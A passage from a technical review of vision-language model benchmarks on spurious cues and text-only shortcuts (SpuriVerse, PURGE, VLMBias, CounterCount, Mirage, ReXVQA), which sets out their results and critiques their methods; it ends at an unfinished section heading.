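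The synthetic pictures show how large this effect is for GPT-4o. They contain the same cues but were not among the pictures GPT-4o originally got wrong. Its accuracy was 30 points higher on them, which moved it from last place to third. Yang and colleagues attribute the general improvement on synthetic pictures to their being simpler, but GPT-4o probably gained at least as much from no longer being tested on its own errors.

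The other models' scores on the original photographs, between 19% and 35%, are more informative. If their errors had nothing to do with GPT-4o's, they would score about as well there as on ordinary questions, so the same questions clearly mislead them too. Shared cues are a likely reason. Some questions may also be hard for every model, and a few may have a doubtful "correct" answer that the reviewers missed.

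Yang and colleagues also compare the synthetic pictures with ordinary questions and attribute the gaps of 33 to 52 points to the cues. This comparison is weak because the ordinary questions are about different things and nobody selected them for difficulty. The ten pictures without the cue would be a much better baseline, since they have the same question and answer, but the paper doesn't report the 15 models' accuracy on them.

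### Prompts and a separate reasoner

In the standard prompt, Yang and colleagues asked the model for a single letter without an explanation. They compared this with a prompt in which they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another in which they warned the model about spurious features and told it to describe them, then answer without using them. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Model and test | Answer only | Step by step | Warning about cues |
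|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original | 16.13 | 25.00 | 41.94 |
| GPT-4o, synthetic | 42.90 | 48.39 | 58.06 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 80.48 | 77.74 | 78.55 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, original | 35.48 | 33.06 | 50.00 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, synthetic | 29.84 | 38.23 | 52.50 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | 69.60 | 70.48 | 69.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 37.90 | 37.90 | 51.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, synthetic | 41.77 | 48.79 | 56.94 |
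| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 70.24 | 74.68 | 72.18 |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the synthetic pictures by 5 to 8 points for all three models, though Yang and colleagues call the effect insignificant. The warning raised it by 15 to 23 points and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary questions. That accuracy should have dropped sharply if the warning had only taught the models to reject the obvious answer.

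A user could add such a warning to any prompt because it doesn't name the cue. But Hosseini and colleagues found that a similar warning increased hallucination in SpurLens, so it may help only on multiple-choice questions. Even with the warning, all three models were at least 15 points less accurate on the synthetic pictures than on ordinary questions.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind MM-SpuBench, combined a vision model with a language model that receives only text, to try to keep the spurious cue from reaching the model that decides the answer. In their paper, *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, the language model sends the vision model simple questions, such as whether the sky is blue, and uses the replies to work out the answer. The vision model is not given the original question and rejects questions that require interpretation,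 such as those about someone's intentions.

After Ye, Li and colleagues trained the language model on 641 other questions, accuracy on SpuriVerse rose from 37.5% to 53.8% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone reached 47.4% when it reasoned step by step. On a sample of ordinary SEEDBench questions, the combined system did about as well as the vision model alone (76.4% against 75.3%). The refusals contributed little, since SpuriVerse accuracy was still 51.4% without them. The benefit may come mostly from asking several specific questions, or from adding a second 7-billion-parameter model.

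### Fine-tuning and its cost

Yang and colleagues got much larger gains from fine-tuning. They split the 124 correlations into groups for training (70%), validation (10%) and testing (20%), so a model trained on umbrellas in the sun would be tested on other cues. They averaged the results over five different splits. The table shows percent accuracy on the test questions, with Llama-3.2-11B first and Qwen2.5-VL-7B second.

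| Training data | Original photographs | Synthetic, with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 / 35.2 | 39.2 / 41.9 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Original photographs | 59.2 / 45.6 | 60.5 / 45.1 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Synthetic, with cue | 80.0 / 78.4 | 79.1 / 75.6 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 51.4 / 38.2 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 71.2 / 64.8 | 68.9 / 64.6 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

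Training on synthetic pictures raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on original photographs from 35.2% to 78.4%. Because the test photographs were real, the model had not just learned to recognise the generator's style. Training on an equally large set of ordinary questions had no such effect, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement either.

The same training lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16.6 for Llama-3.2-11B. For Qwen, misleading cues would have to appear in about a quarter of all questions before the gain outweighed the loss. Adding ordinary questions to the training data halved the loss for both models but also reduced the gain. Training Qwen on the original photographs alone did not lower its accuracy on ordinary questions, but the gain was only 10 points, and each test contained only about 25 photographs.

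In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the training set the same size and varied the share of correlations with synthetic cue pictures from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points. They filled the rest with random questions from the source benchmarks. As the share rose, both models improved on unfamiliar cues and got worse on ordinary questions.

### Did the models learn to ignore cues?

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and looking at the whole scene. They argue that accuracy fell on ordinary questions because models normally depend on shortcuts for some of their accuracy.

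A simpler explanation is that the models learned to avoid the most salient option. In every synthetic training picture, the cue points to a wrong answer. Umbrellas appear in sunshine but not in rain, so a model could do well by rejecting the answer associated with the umbrella. The same habit would cause errors on ordinary questions, where a prominent object usually points to the right answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not learn the simplest form of this habit, which would be to reverse all its original answers. If it had, its accuracy would be at most 64.8% on the original photographs, where it reached 78.4%, and at most 18.8% on ordinary questions, where it scored 67.2%. It may still have learned a more selective habit that applies only when something in the picture strongly suggests an answer.

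Pictures in which the cue and the correct answer agree would help to show whether a model has learned to use the whole scene or only to reject the cue. If a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in the rain, a model that uses the whole scene should still answer that it is raining, while one that has learned to reject umbrellas as a cue might answer that it is sunny. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a note in the image or the text supports either the right option or a wrong one. The paper also points out that a model can resist a misleading cue by choosing another wrong option, so the answer alone does not show whether it recognised the cue.

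Ye, Li and colleagues found that the correct answer is option B in more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions, so a model that always chose B would score over 60% without looking at the picture. One likely reason is that many questions offer "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. When a cue causes an error, the model often reports something that isn't there, so the right answer is "No".

When Ye, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on their 641 questions, its accuracy on SpuriVerse rose from 39.6% to 50.2%. When they shuffled the answer options, it rose only from 39.8% to 40.2%. The gain that Yang and colleagues saw in the same model after training on ordinary questions may also have depended on the order of the options.

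A preference for B could also account for part of the much larger gains from synthetic pictures, because the training and test questions come from the same lopsided collection and Yang and colleagues describe no shuffling of the answer options. It would also explain some of the loss on ordinary questions if their correct answers are more evenly spread. But it can hardly explain the whole effect, since both models scored well above what they would get by always answering B. The experiment would be easy to repeat with shuffled options, but shuffling would not remove a preference for "No", so the test would also need questions whose correct answer is "Yes".

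The evidence for a general skill is therefore suggestive at best. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that pairs normal images with misleading ones, gives another reason for doubt. It describes shortcuts as hard to remove when models are trained on correct answers without the reasons for them, which is how Yang and colleagues trained theirs.

### PURGE: unlearning the link between objects and backgrounds

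PURGE, the method from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026), targets a narrower problem than SpuriVerse does. It tries to stop a model from reporting an object because of its usual surroundings. The variant that did best on MM-SpuBench finds cues with the SpurLens procedure and then minimises

L = −E_keep[ log P(yes) ] + (2λ/β) E_forget[ log(1 + (P(yes) / P₀(yes))^β) ]

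E_keep is an average over the training photographs that show the object without the cue, and E_forget is an average over those that show the cue without the object. The first term rewards the model for answering "yes" when the object is there. The second term penalises the model for staying close to P₀, the probability it gave to "yes" before this training, when only the cue is there. This pressure eases as the probability falls, which reduces the risk of damaging the model's other abilities. λ and β control how strongly and how sharply the penalty applies.

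Another variant uses masked images, and a third sorts examples by whether the model answered correctly, including on photographs from which an inpainting program had removed the object.

The paper tested all three variants on three sets of images that lacked the object but kept its surroundings. The untrained model reported the object in 56% to 65% of these images, and the trained models did so in 12% to 23%. Some of the remaining reports may be correct, because in the set with removed objects, a separate detector confirmed the removal in only 80% of a sample of edited images. However, a manual check of a tenth of the data found no failed removals.

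A model that answered "no" to every question would get a perfect score on these images. PURGE evidently didn't just make LLaVA-1.6-7B say "no" more often, because the model's detection rate for objects that were present in POPE's images also rose, from 54.5% to 96.2%.

The paper also reports tests of the SpurLens-based variant on all four combinations of object and cue, including those left out of training. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

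| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60 → 83 | 52 → 77 | 32 → 59 | 45 → 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70 → 87 | 65 → 80 | 46 → 63 | 58 → 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 → 72 | 62 → 75 | 47 → 58 | 58 → 68 |

SpuriVerse's fine-tuning experiment lacks this kind of control. PURGE's training examples would also reward a model that does the opposite of what the cue suggests and reports hydrants only where there is no street. Such a model would get worse on pictures of hydrants in streets and on pictures with neither, but all three models improved on both.

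However, the table provides little evidence that the models now rely less on cues. The hallucination gap, which is the difference between the last two columns, fell from 13 points to 11 for LLaVA and from 11 to 10 for Qwen3.5, and stayed at 12 for Qwen3-VL. The models became better at judging whether an object was present, but the cue misled them almost as much as before.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low, like the paper's starting score for LLaVA on POPE. Before training, LLaVA was wrong on 55% of the images with neither object nor cue, which is worse than guessing and far above the 2.7% error rate that Hosseini and colleagues measured on COCO. The results after training are inconsistent too, since LLaVA was still wrong on 41% of the cue-only images in this test, compared with 15% to 20% for the three variants on the cue-only images in the object-free test.

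The results for CLIP on Waterbirds are more convincing. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.9% to 79.6%, while average accuracy stayed at about 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy almost as much, to 77.1%, but lowered average accuracy to 81.3%.

PURGE seems to avoid the large drop in performance that Yang and colleagues measured. Among 4,000 POPE questions, it corrected 940 of LLaVA's wrong answers and made only 12 correct ones wrong. But those questions take the same form as the training questions, so a loss is unlikely to appear there. Scores also rose on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test that includes counting and spatial questions. The PURGE paper has no results for SpuriVerse or for a broad sample of ordinary questions like the one on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 14 points.

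## VLMBias: familiar things with one detail changed

A model that recognises a dog can say it has four legs without examining them. VLMBias exposes this shortcut with pictures of five-legged dogs. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered one feature of a well-known thing and asked a neutral question about it, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The misleading cue is usually the thing's identity, which nearly always points to the right answer outside the test.

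### How the test works

The benchmark contains 464 different pictures, each at three sizes. o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each from the side and then added a leg. Vo and colleagues kept the 91 in which the extra leg was clearly visible: 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also produced the altered logos, which appear on realistic cars and shoes, and code drew the other five subjects. The team reviewed the generated pictures by hand and threw out poor or debatable ones. The generators had the same weakness as the models under test. When asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four.

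Each picture comes with two differently worded counting questions and a yes/no question such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The bias rate is the share of counting answers that give the usual number, such as "3" for an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. This measure separates the error that a shortcut would produce from other miscounts.

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. As a control, they first showed the models 66 unaltered pictures, and all five answered every question correctly. On the altered pictures, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer. The table gives averages over the five models, in percent.

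| Subject | What changes | Pictures | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 91 | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | Number of stripes, rings, points or curves | 69 | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 40 | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 48 | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 28 | 2.26 | 93.45 |
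| Optical illusions | Sizes or angles that reverse the textbook answer | 132 | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 56 | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The control confirms that the models have learned the usual facts, but it does not show that they can count, since a model that made no use of the legs in the image would also score 100% on ordinary animals.

The illusions distort the averages somewhat. Half of those pictures are unaltered and the questions are yes/no, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores 50%. GPT-4.1 came close to this, scoring 92.17% on the originals and 5.05% on the altered versions. The published bias rate for illusions also seems to count every wrong answer, even one that differs from the textbook answer. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4% and the average bias rate is 80.1%.

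Some altered details are also small. The models answered correctly for 17.57% of the shoe logos but only 0.44% of the car logos, which take up much less of the picture. The extra legs, however, are easy for people to see. In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were correct 50% of the time. About a third of their answers gave the usual number, so people in a hurry evidently rely on it too, though far less often than the models do.

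### Hiding the familiar subject

If models give the usual answer because they recognise the subject, hiding most of the subject should make them more accurate. Vo and colleagues removed the "background" from the pictures and asked the same counting questions. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%.

This experiment uses "background" in an unusual sense. In a related test, Vo and colleagues describe cropping each animal picture to its lower half, which contains the legs. That removes most of the dog as well as the grass behind it. The result is therefore good evidence that the subject's identity drives the answers, but little evidence about the effect of scenery of the kind that CounterAnimal tests.

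The bias rate also fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose. Wrong answers other than the usual fact rose from 7% to 27% of all answers after the change. Many models that stopped giving the usual number still failed to give the right one, so the familiar subject cannot be the only difficulty. Cropping also makes counting easier by leaving less to search through, which may account for part of the gain.

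By contrast, average accuracy fell by 4.49 points when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name, for example "Adidas", above the picture. Naming the subject in the question lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 7.09 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2.41.

### Longer reasoning

Vo and colleagues also compared accuracy with the amount of text that o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 generated while reasoning. Accuracy on a subset of the questions rose with length to about 40%, then declined. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest reasoning tended to end in a wrong number other than the usual one. They attribute the decline in accuracy to "overthinking".

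The data don't establish that longer reasoning reduces accuracy. The models set the length of their own reasoning, and they probably reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. Accuracy could then fall as reasoning gets longer even if every extra step helped. A fair test would use the same pictures with different limits on reasoning length.

A lack of reasoning is easier to show. o3 used no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions. When o4-mini had access to tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, it used them on only 29.66% of the questions. Its overall accuracy was 25.08% with access to the tools and 23.18% without. It scored 51.59% on the questions where it used them, though these may have been easier.

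Instructions helped little. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70.

### A misleading pattern inside the picture

Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model can have memorised the answers. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells per side, and each cell contains dots or tally marks. The outermost cells have one mark each, the cells in the next ring have two, and so on towards the centre. One cell breaks this rule, for example by having one mark too few, and the question is about that cell.

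The models answered 22.44% of these questions correctly. Of their wrong answers, 56.02% were the number that the pattern predicts. Vo and colleagues conclude that models are also biased towards patterns within a picture.

Another explanation is that the models sometimes read the wrong cell. The neighbouring cells in the same ring all contain the number that the pattern predicts, so a model that was off by one cell would often give the "biased" answer. Asking about an ordinary cell whose neighbours all have different numbers would show how often this happens.

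The grids test whether the models extend the pattern by filling in a detail from its surroundings. If they do, the behavior is related to reliance on a spurious correlation but does not fit the usual definition, because the regularity exists only in the picture and not in the training data.

### Is the number of legs a spurious correlation?

Dogs almost always have four legs, so the link between "dog" and "four" is much more reliable than the link between a street and a hydrant. It is still spurious in the sense that being a dog goes along with "four" in the training data but does not make "four" true of this picture. The question is about the animal shown, so its visible legs determine the answer. The strength of the link can lead a model to rely on it instead.

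One might still defend the models' answers as statistically reasonable. Suppose one in 100,000 dog photographs shows a dog with five legs, and the visual evidence a model detects is 1,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are still about 100 to 1 that the dog has four. In an ordinary photograph, a fifth leg more often belongs to a second dog than to a five-legged one.

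This defence works only if the visual evidence is weak. People who look at the same pictures for two seconds have no doubt about the fifth leg, so a model with good vision should not need to rely on the odds. The odds also depend on why someone is asking. People usually ask how many legs a dog has, or how many stripes a logo has, when they suspect something unusual, such as a counterfeit shoe or, in medical images, unusual anatomy.

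The models might also have understood the question as one about dogs in general. However, "Count the legs of this animal" is harder to read that way than "How many legs does this animal have?", and average accuracy was almost the same for both types of wording (17.65% and 16.45%).

### Bias or poor counting?

Poor counting would also lower scores on VLMBias, and several results suggest that it is part of the problem. The five models got every question about Go boards wrong, but a standard board has 19 lines each way, and 19 lines are hard to tell from 20 even for a model with no expectation about the number. A high bias rate does not rule this explanation out, because 19 is the best guess for a model that can tell only that there are roughly 19 lines.

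Giving the models examples separates the two problems more clearly. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini labelled pictures of a normal and a five-legged animal, with a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate on animals fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, because almost four in five answers were now some other wrong number. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but it could have scored about 75% by repeating the "5" from the example, since three quarters of the test animals have five legs.

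Training for the task makes a large difference. Moondream-2B, a very small model that marks each object's position before counting, reached 74.36% on the altered animals. The pictures therefore contain enough information to count the legs, and locating each leg seems to matter more than model size.

#### Does the language model discard the evidence?

Vo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision to find out where the information gets lost. A classifier trained on the vision encoder's output could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, and one trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.08%. The full model scored 49.71% because it answered "four" for nearly every animal.

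Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model's knowledge then overrides it. However, if the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, as the procedure for the main test suggests, the classifier may have recognized them by traces of that editing rather than by the extra leg.

The same experiment with plain rectangles avoids that problem. A classifier distinguished four rectangles from five with 99.42% accuracy, but the full model reached only 65.52%. This small model evidently makes poor use of what its encoder provides even when no prior knowledge could mislead it, and it does worse still when the image shows a familiar animal.

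#### CounterCount: small numbers and matched pairs

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the numbers small so that counting skill matters less. It has 554 pairs of generated pictures, one normal and one edited, such as a parrot with two legs and the same parrot with four. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including animals, buildings, vehicles, food and logos. The question is the same for both pictures, and in the main test the model chooses from four numbers, including the usual count and the count in the edited picture.

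On average, 16 models answered correctly for 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on majority votes among 25 participants, which hide individual mistakes. The models chose the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures and one of the other two wrong options for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with the third expected from guessing.

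Accuracy on edited pictures was 69% when the correct answer was two and fell to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline, even though counting becomes harder as numbers grow, which suggests that models often recall those answers. The drop on edited pictures shows that counting skill matters too, but weak counting can hardly explain why models failed on almost a third of the edited pictures where the correct answer was two.

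Models also gave the usual count more often when parts were missing (64% to 67% of pictures) than when parts were added (22% to 36%). Part of this difference may be sensible inference, because a cat photographed with three visible legs normally has a hidden fourth. CounterCount's reviewers checked that the edited region was in full view, but that information isn't available to a model.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the shortcut:

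- Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points.
- Warning the model that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Turning on reasoning raised it by 3.8 points in the four models they tested.
- Increasing the model's internal attention to the counted parts raised it by 3.3 points in the 14 open models, using the best of 12 settings for each.

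They take these gains as a sign that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. That is plausible, but each method closes at most about a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and edited pictures. Blurring also helped far less than removing the background did in VLMBias, possibly because models can still recognize the animal from a leg or feather that is in focus.

Models also miss oddities that involve no counting. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, asked six models questions about 499 pictures of unusual scenes, with no accompanying text. Accuracy ranged from 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5. A language model had written the questions so that common sense would suggest an answer, which makes some of them easy to misread as general questions. Claude's accuracy rose to 52.3% when the prompt included a false description of the scene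 and told Claude to prioritise the image, so it could evidently recognise much more than its first score indicated.

The experiments suggest that familiarity causes most errors when the numbers are small, but VLMBias's average also reflects boards, small logos and grids that would be difficult even without a misleading expectation.

### Newer models

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 30.72%. Its progress was very uneven. It answered 84.72% of the chess-piece questions correctly but only 4.76% of those about animals' legs. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists scores for several other models, along with their results on CountBench, an ordinary counting test (accuracy in percent):

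| Model | VLMBias | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 | 96.3 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both score 91% on CountBench, so a general inability to count cannot explain their low scores on VLMBias. But the two tests differ in more than familiarity, since VLMBias also includes illusions and crowded boards. The VLMBias scores here are also not strictly comparable with the original ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scores 24.3% here but 16.02% in Vo and colleagues' own test.

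ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports the highest score so far, 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro, against 28.0% for GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier model in the same family, Seed1.5-VL, scored 26.5%. This rapid improvement shows that the weakness is not inherent in multimodal language models, but it is unclear whether Seed2.0 Pro examines pictures more carefully in general or has been trained on similar material, which anyone can generate with the benchmark's public code.

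None of these models belongs to the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generation, so the scores don't show whether the strongest current systems have solved the test. CounterCount includes two models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and neither solved the problem with reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on normal pictures, 96.9%, but reached only 47.5% on the edited ones. Two much smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the edited pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%.

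## Visual questions answered without the image

VLMBias uses pictures that contradict common knowledge, which lets it catch models that answer from memory. Ordinary test pictures rarely contradict it, so a model can often answer correctly without seeing them.

### Knowledge and answer patterns

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text-only shortcuts based on knowledge from those based on patterns in a test's answers. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it knows about kitchen appliances. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning with videos of rooms, a model can get over half of the counting questions right by always answering "2". In the depth questions of CV-Bench, another visual test, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none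 of the 42 that involve one.

Removing the image shows how well a model can answer from what it already knows, but not how well it could answer after learning a test's answer patterns. Brown and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision with language models of three sizes. Without images, its scores rose with language model size on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. General knowledge evidently helps little on VSI-Bench, but a model could still learn the benchmark's answer patterns by training on questions made with the same templates.

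### Descriptions of images that were never there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) tests what models do when the image is missing. The Stanford team wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture, ten in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. They sent the questions to the models without a picture and didn't mention that it was missing. If a question could also be read as a general one, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then checked each response for any mention of the missing image or any uncertainty. A response with neither counted as a "mirage".

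The frontier models in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The judge receives only the text of the response, so it could misclassify some answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with those from a smaller judge model given the same prompt. The labels agreed closely when the picture was blank, the case most like a missing image, but the smaller judge overcounted mirages when the model being tested received a real but unrelated picture.

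The prompt also affects the results. Most rates rose to between 90% and 100% when Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence. By contrast, the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested on black pictures reported an absent object only a few percent of the time, but the questions in that test allowed "no" as an answer.

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The prompt falsely listed one attachment. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. This may be because people mostly photograph moles that worry them and medical collections favour noteworthy cases.

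Newer models behave similarly. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Each question came with the right picture, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from another field, or a black one. When given an ordinary prompt and a wrong or black picture, the models answered 76% to 100% of the questions instead of declining. The published rates, 57.3% to 75.0%, are lower because the denominator includes the quarter of questions that had the right picture.

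### Accuracy with and without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran six existing benchmarks with and without images on four models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3). For each model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models averaged 70–80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were generally the highest.

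Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. With images, it scored 76.0%, which is 28.1 percentage points higher. Its score without images was therefore 63% of its score with them.

The ratio is easy to mistake for an accuracy, and a summary on the website of NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, presented the 70–80% as one. Lucky guesses also raise the ratio. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so a model that scored 76% with images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 33%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers its ratio from 63% to 45%. Guessing has a larger effect on VQA-RAD, a radiology test, because all 430 questions the study used have yes/no answers. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 67%.

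Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The table shows the resulting accuracy without images, the accuracy with images, and the ratio of the two in brackets, all in percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9 / 76.0 (63) | 49.6 / 68.0 (73) | 44.6 / 81.0 (55) |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 (67) | 49.2 / 65.9 (75) | 37.9 / 77.8 (49) |
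| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 (71) | 44.9 / 63.5 (71) | 32.1 / 68.8 (47) |

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's ratios are below 50%, which contradicts the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run. If the counts are right, the most accurate of the three models also gained the most from the images, by 36 to 40 points on each benchmark.

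The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models on ten sets of questions, including some that require reading text in the picture. These are the average accuracies for seven of the sets, in percent:

| Benchmark | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 12 | 89 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9 | 84 |
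| InfographicVQA | 34 | 88 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 31 | 67 |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61 | 74 |
| MicroVQA | 57 | 60 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41 | 43 |

The ratio would be about 13% for DocVQA and 95% for MedXpertQA-MM. A model can't guess the total on an invoice without seeing it, whereas a medical exam question often describes the patient in enough detail to suggest a diagnosis. A tight limit on answer length also left little room for reasoning, which probably lowered the scores with images on MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.5 contributes little to these averages because it returned no text for 79% of the questions asked without images.

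### A text-only model takes a chest X-ray test

Asadi and colleagues' most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. According to *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without seeing the X-rays. This was meant to stop GPT-4o from inventing findings. It also means that any patterns in how GPT-4o words right and wrong options can appear in both the training and the test questions.

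To test how much such habits could help a model, Asadi and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images. It came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to include the questions. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 of the public training questions and their answers, without the X-rays, and then tested it on questions that were not in its training data.

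The text-only model scored higher than every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Although it had no access to the X-rays, it described them in explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

Asadi and colleagues attribute this to hidden cues in the wording and structure of the questions, but do not identify the cues. Right answers may keep the cautious phrasing of a radiology report, such as "mild scarring", while wrong ones may more often name a dramatic disease. Pal and colleagues had radiologists review samples of the questions for accuracy and checked that the questions required specialist knowledge. Neither check would reveal whether a model could answer without the X-ray.

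The comparison with radiologists favours the text-only model. The human scores come from three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best scored 77.27%. The model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the residents were not. The experiment is strong evidence that ReXVQA rewards text-only shortcuts, but a comparison with a multimodal model trained on the same questions with the X-rays would better show how much the images add.

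Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on ReXVQA with no X-rays. Even without special training, the models averaged 61%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Why models score lower when told to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reasons. It was less accurate on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

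Their explanation is that the two prompts lead models to answer in different ways. When the prompt says the image is missing, a model reasons cautiously from the question and picks the most likely option. When it doesn't, the model responds as if there were an image. It describes a plausible picture and answers from that description, which may bring in associations it would not otherwise use. Asked about cells after a drug treatment, it might describe the effect that such experiments usually produce. Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that models also use patterns specific to a benchmark.

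This explanation is plausible but untested. The guessing instruction also required a written reason, and it followed a prompt to answer from the image. That contradiction alone could have lowered accuracy. The comparison also covers only one model. Whatever the cause, designers who use only a guessing prompt will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image.

### What B-Clean removes

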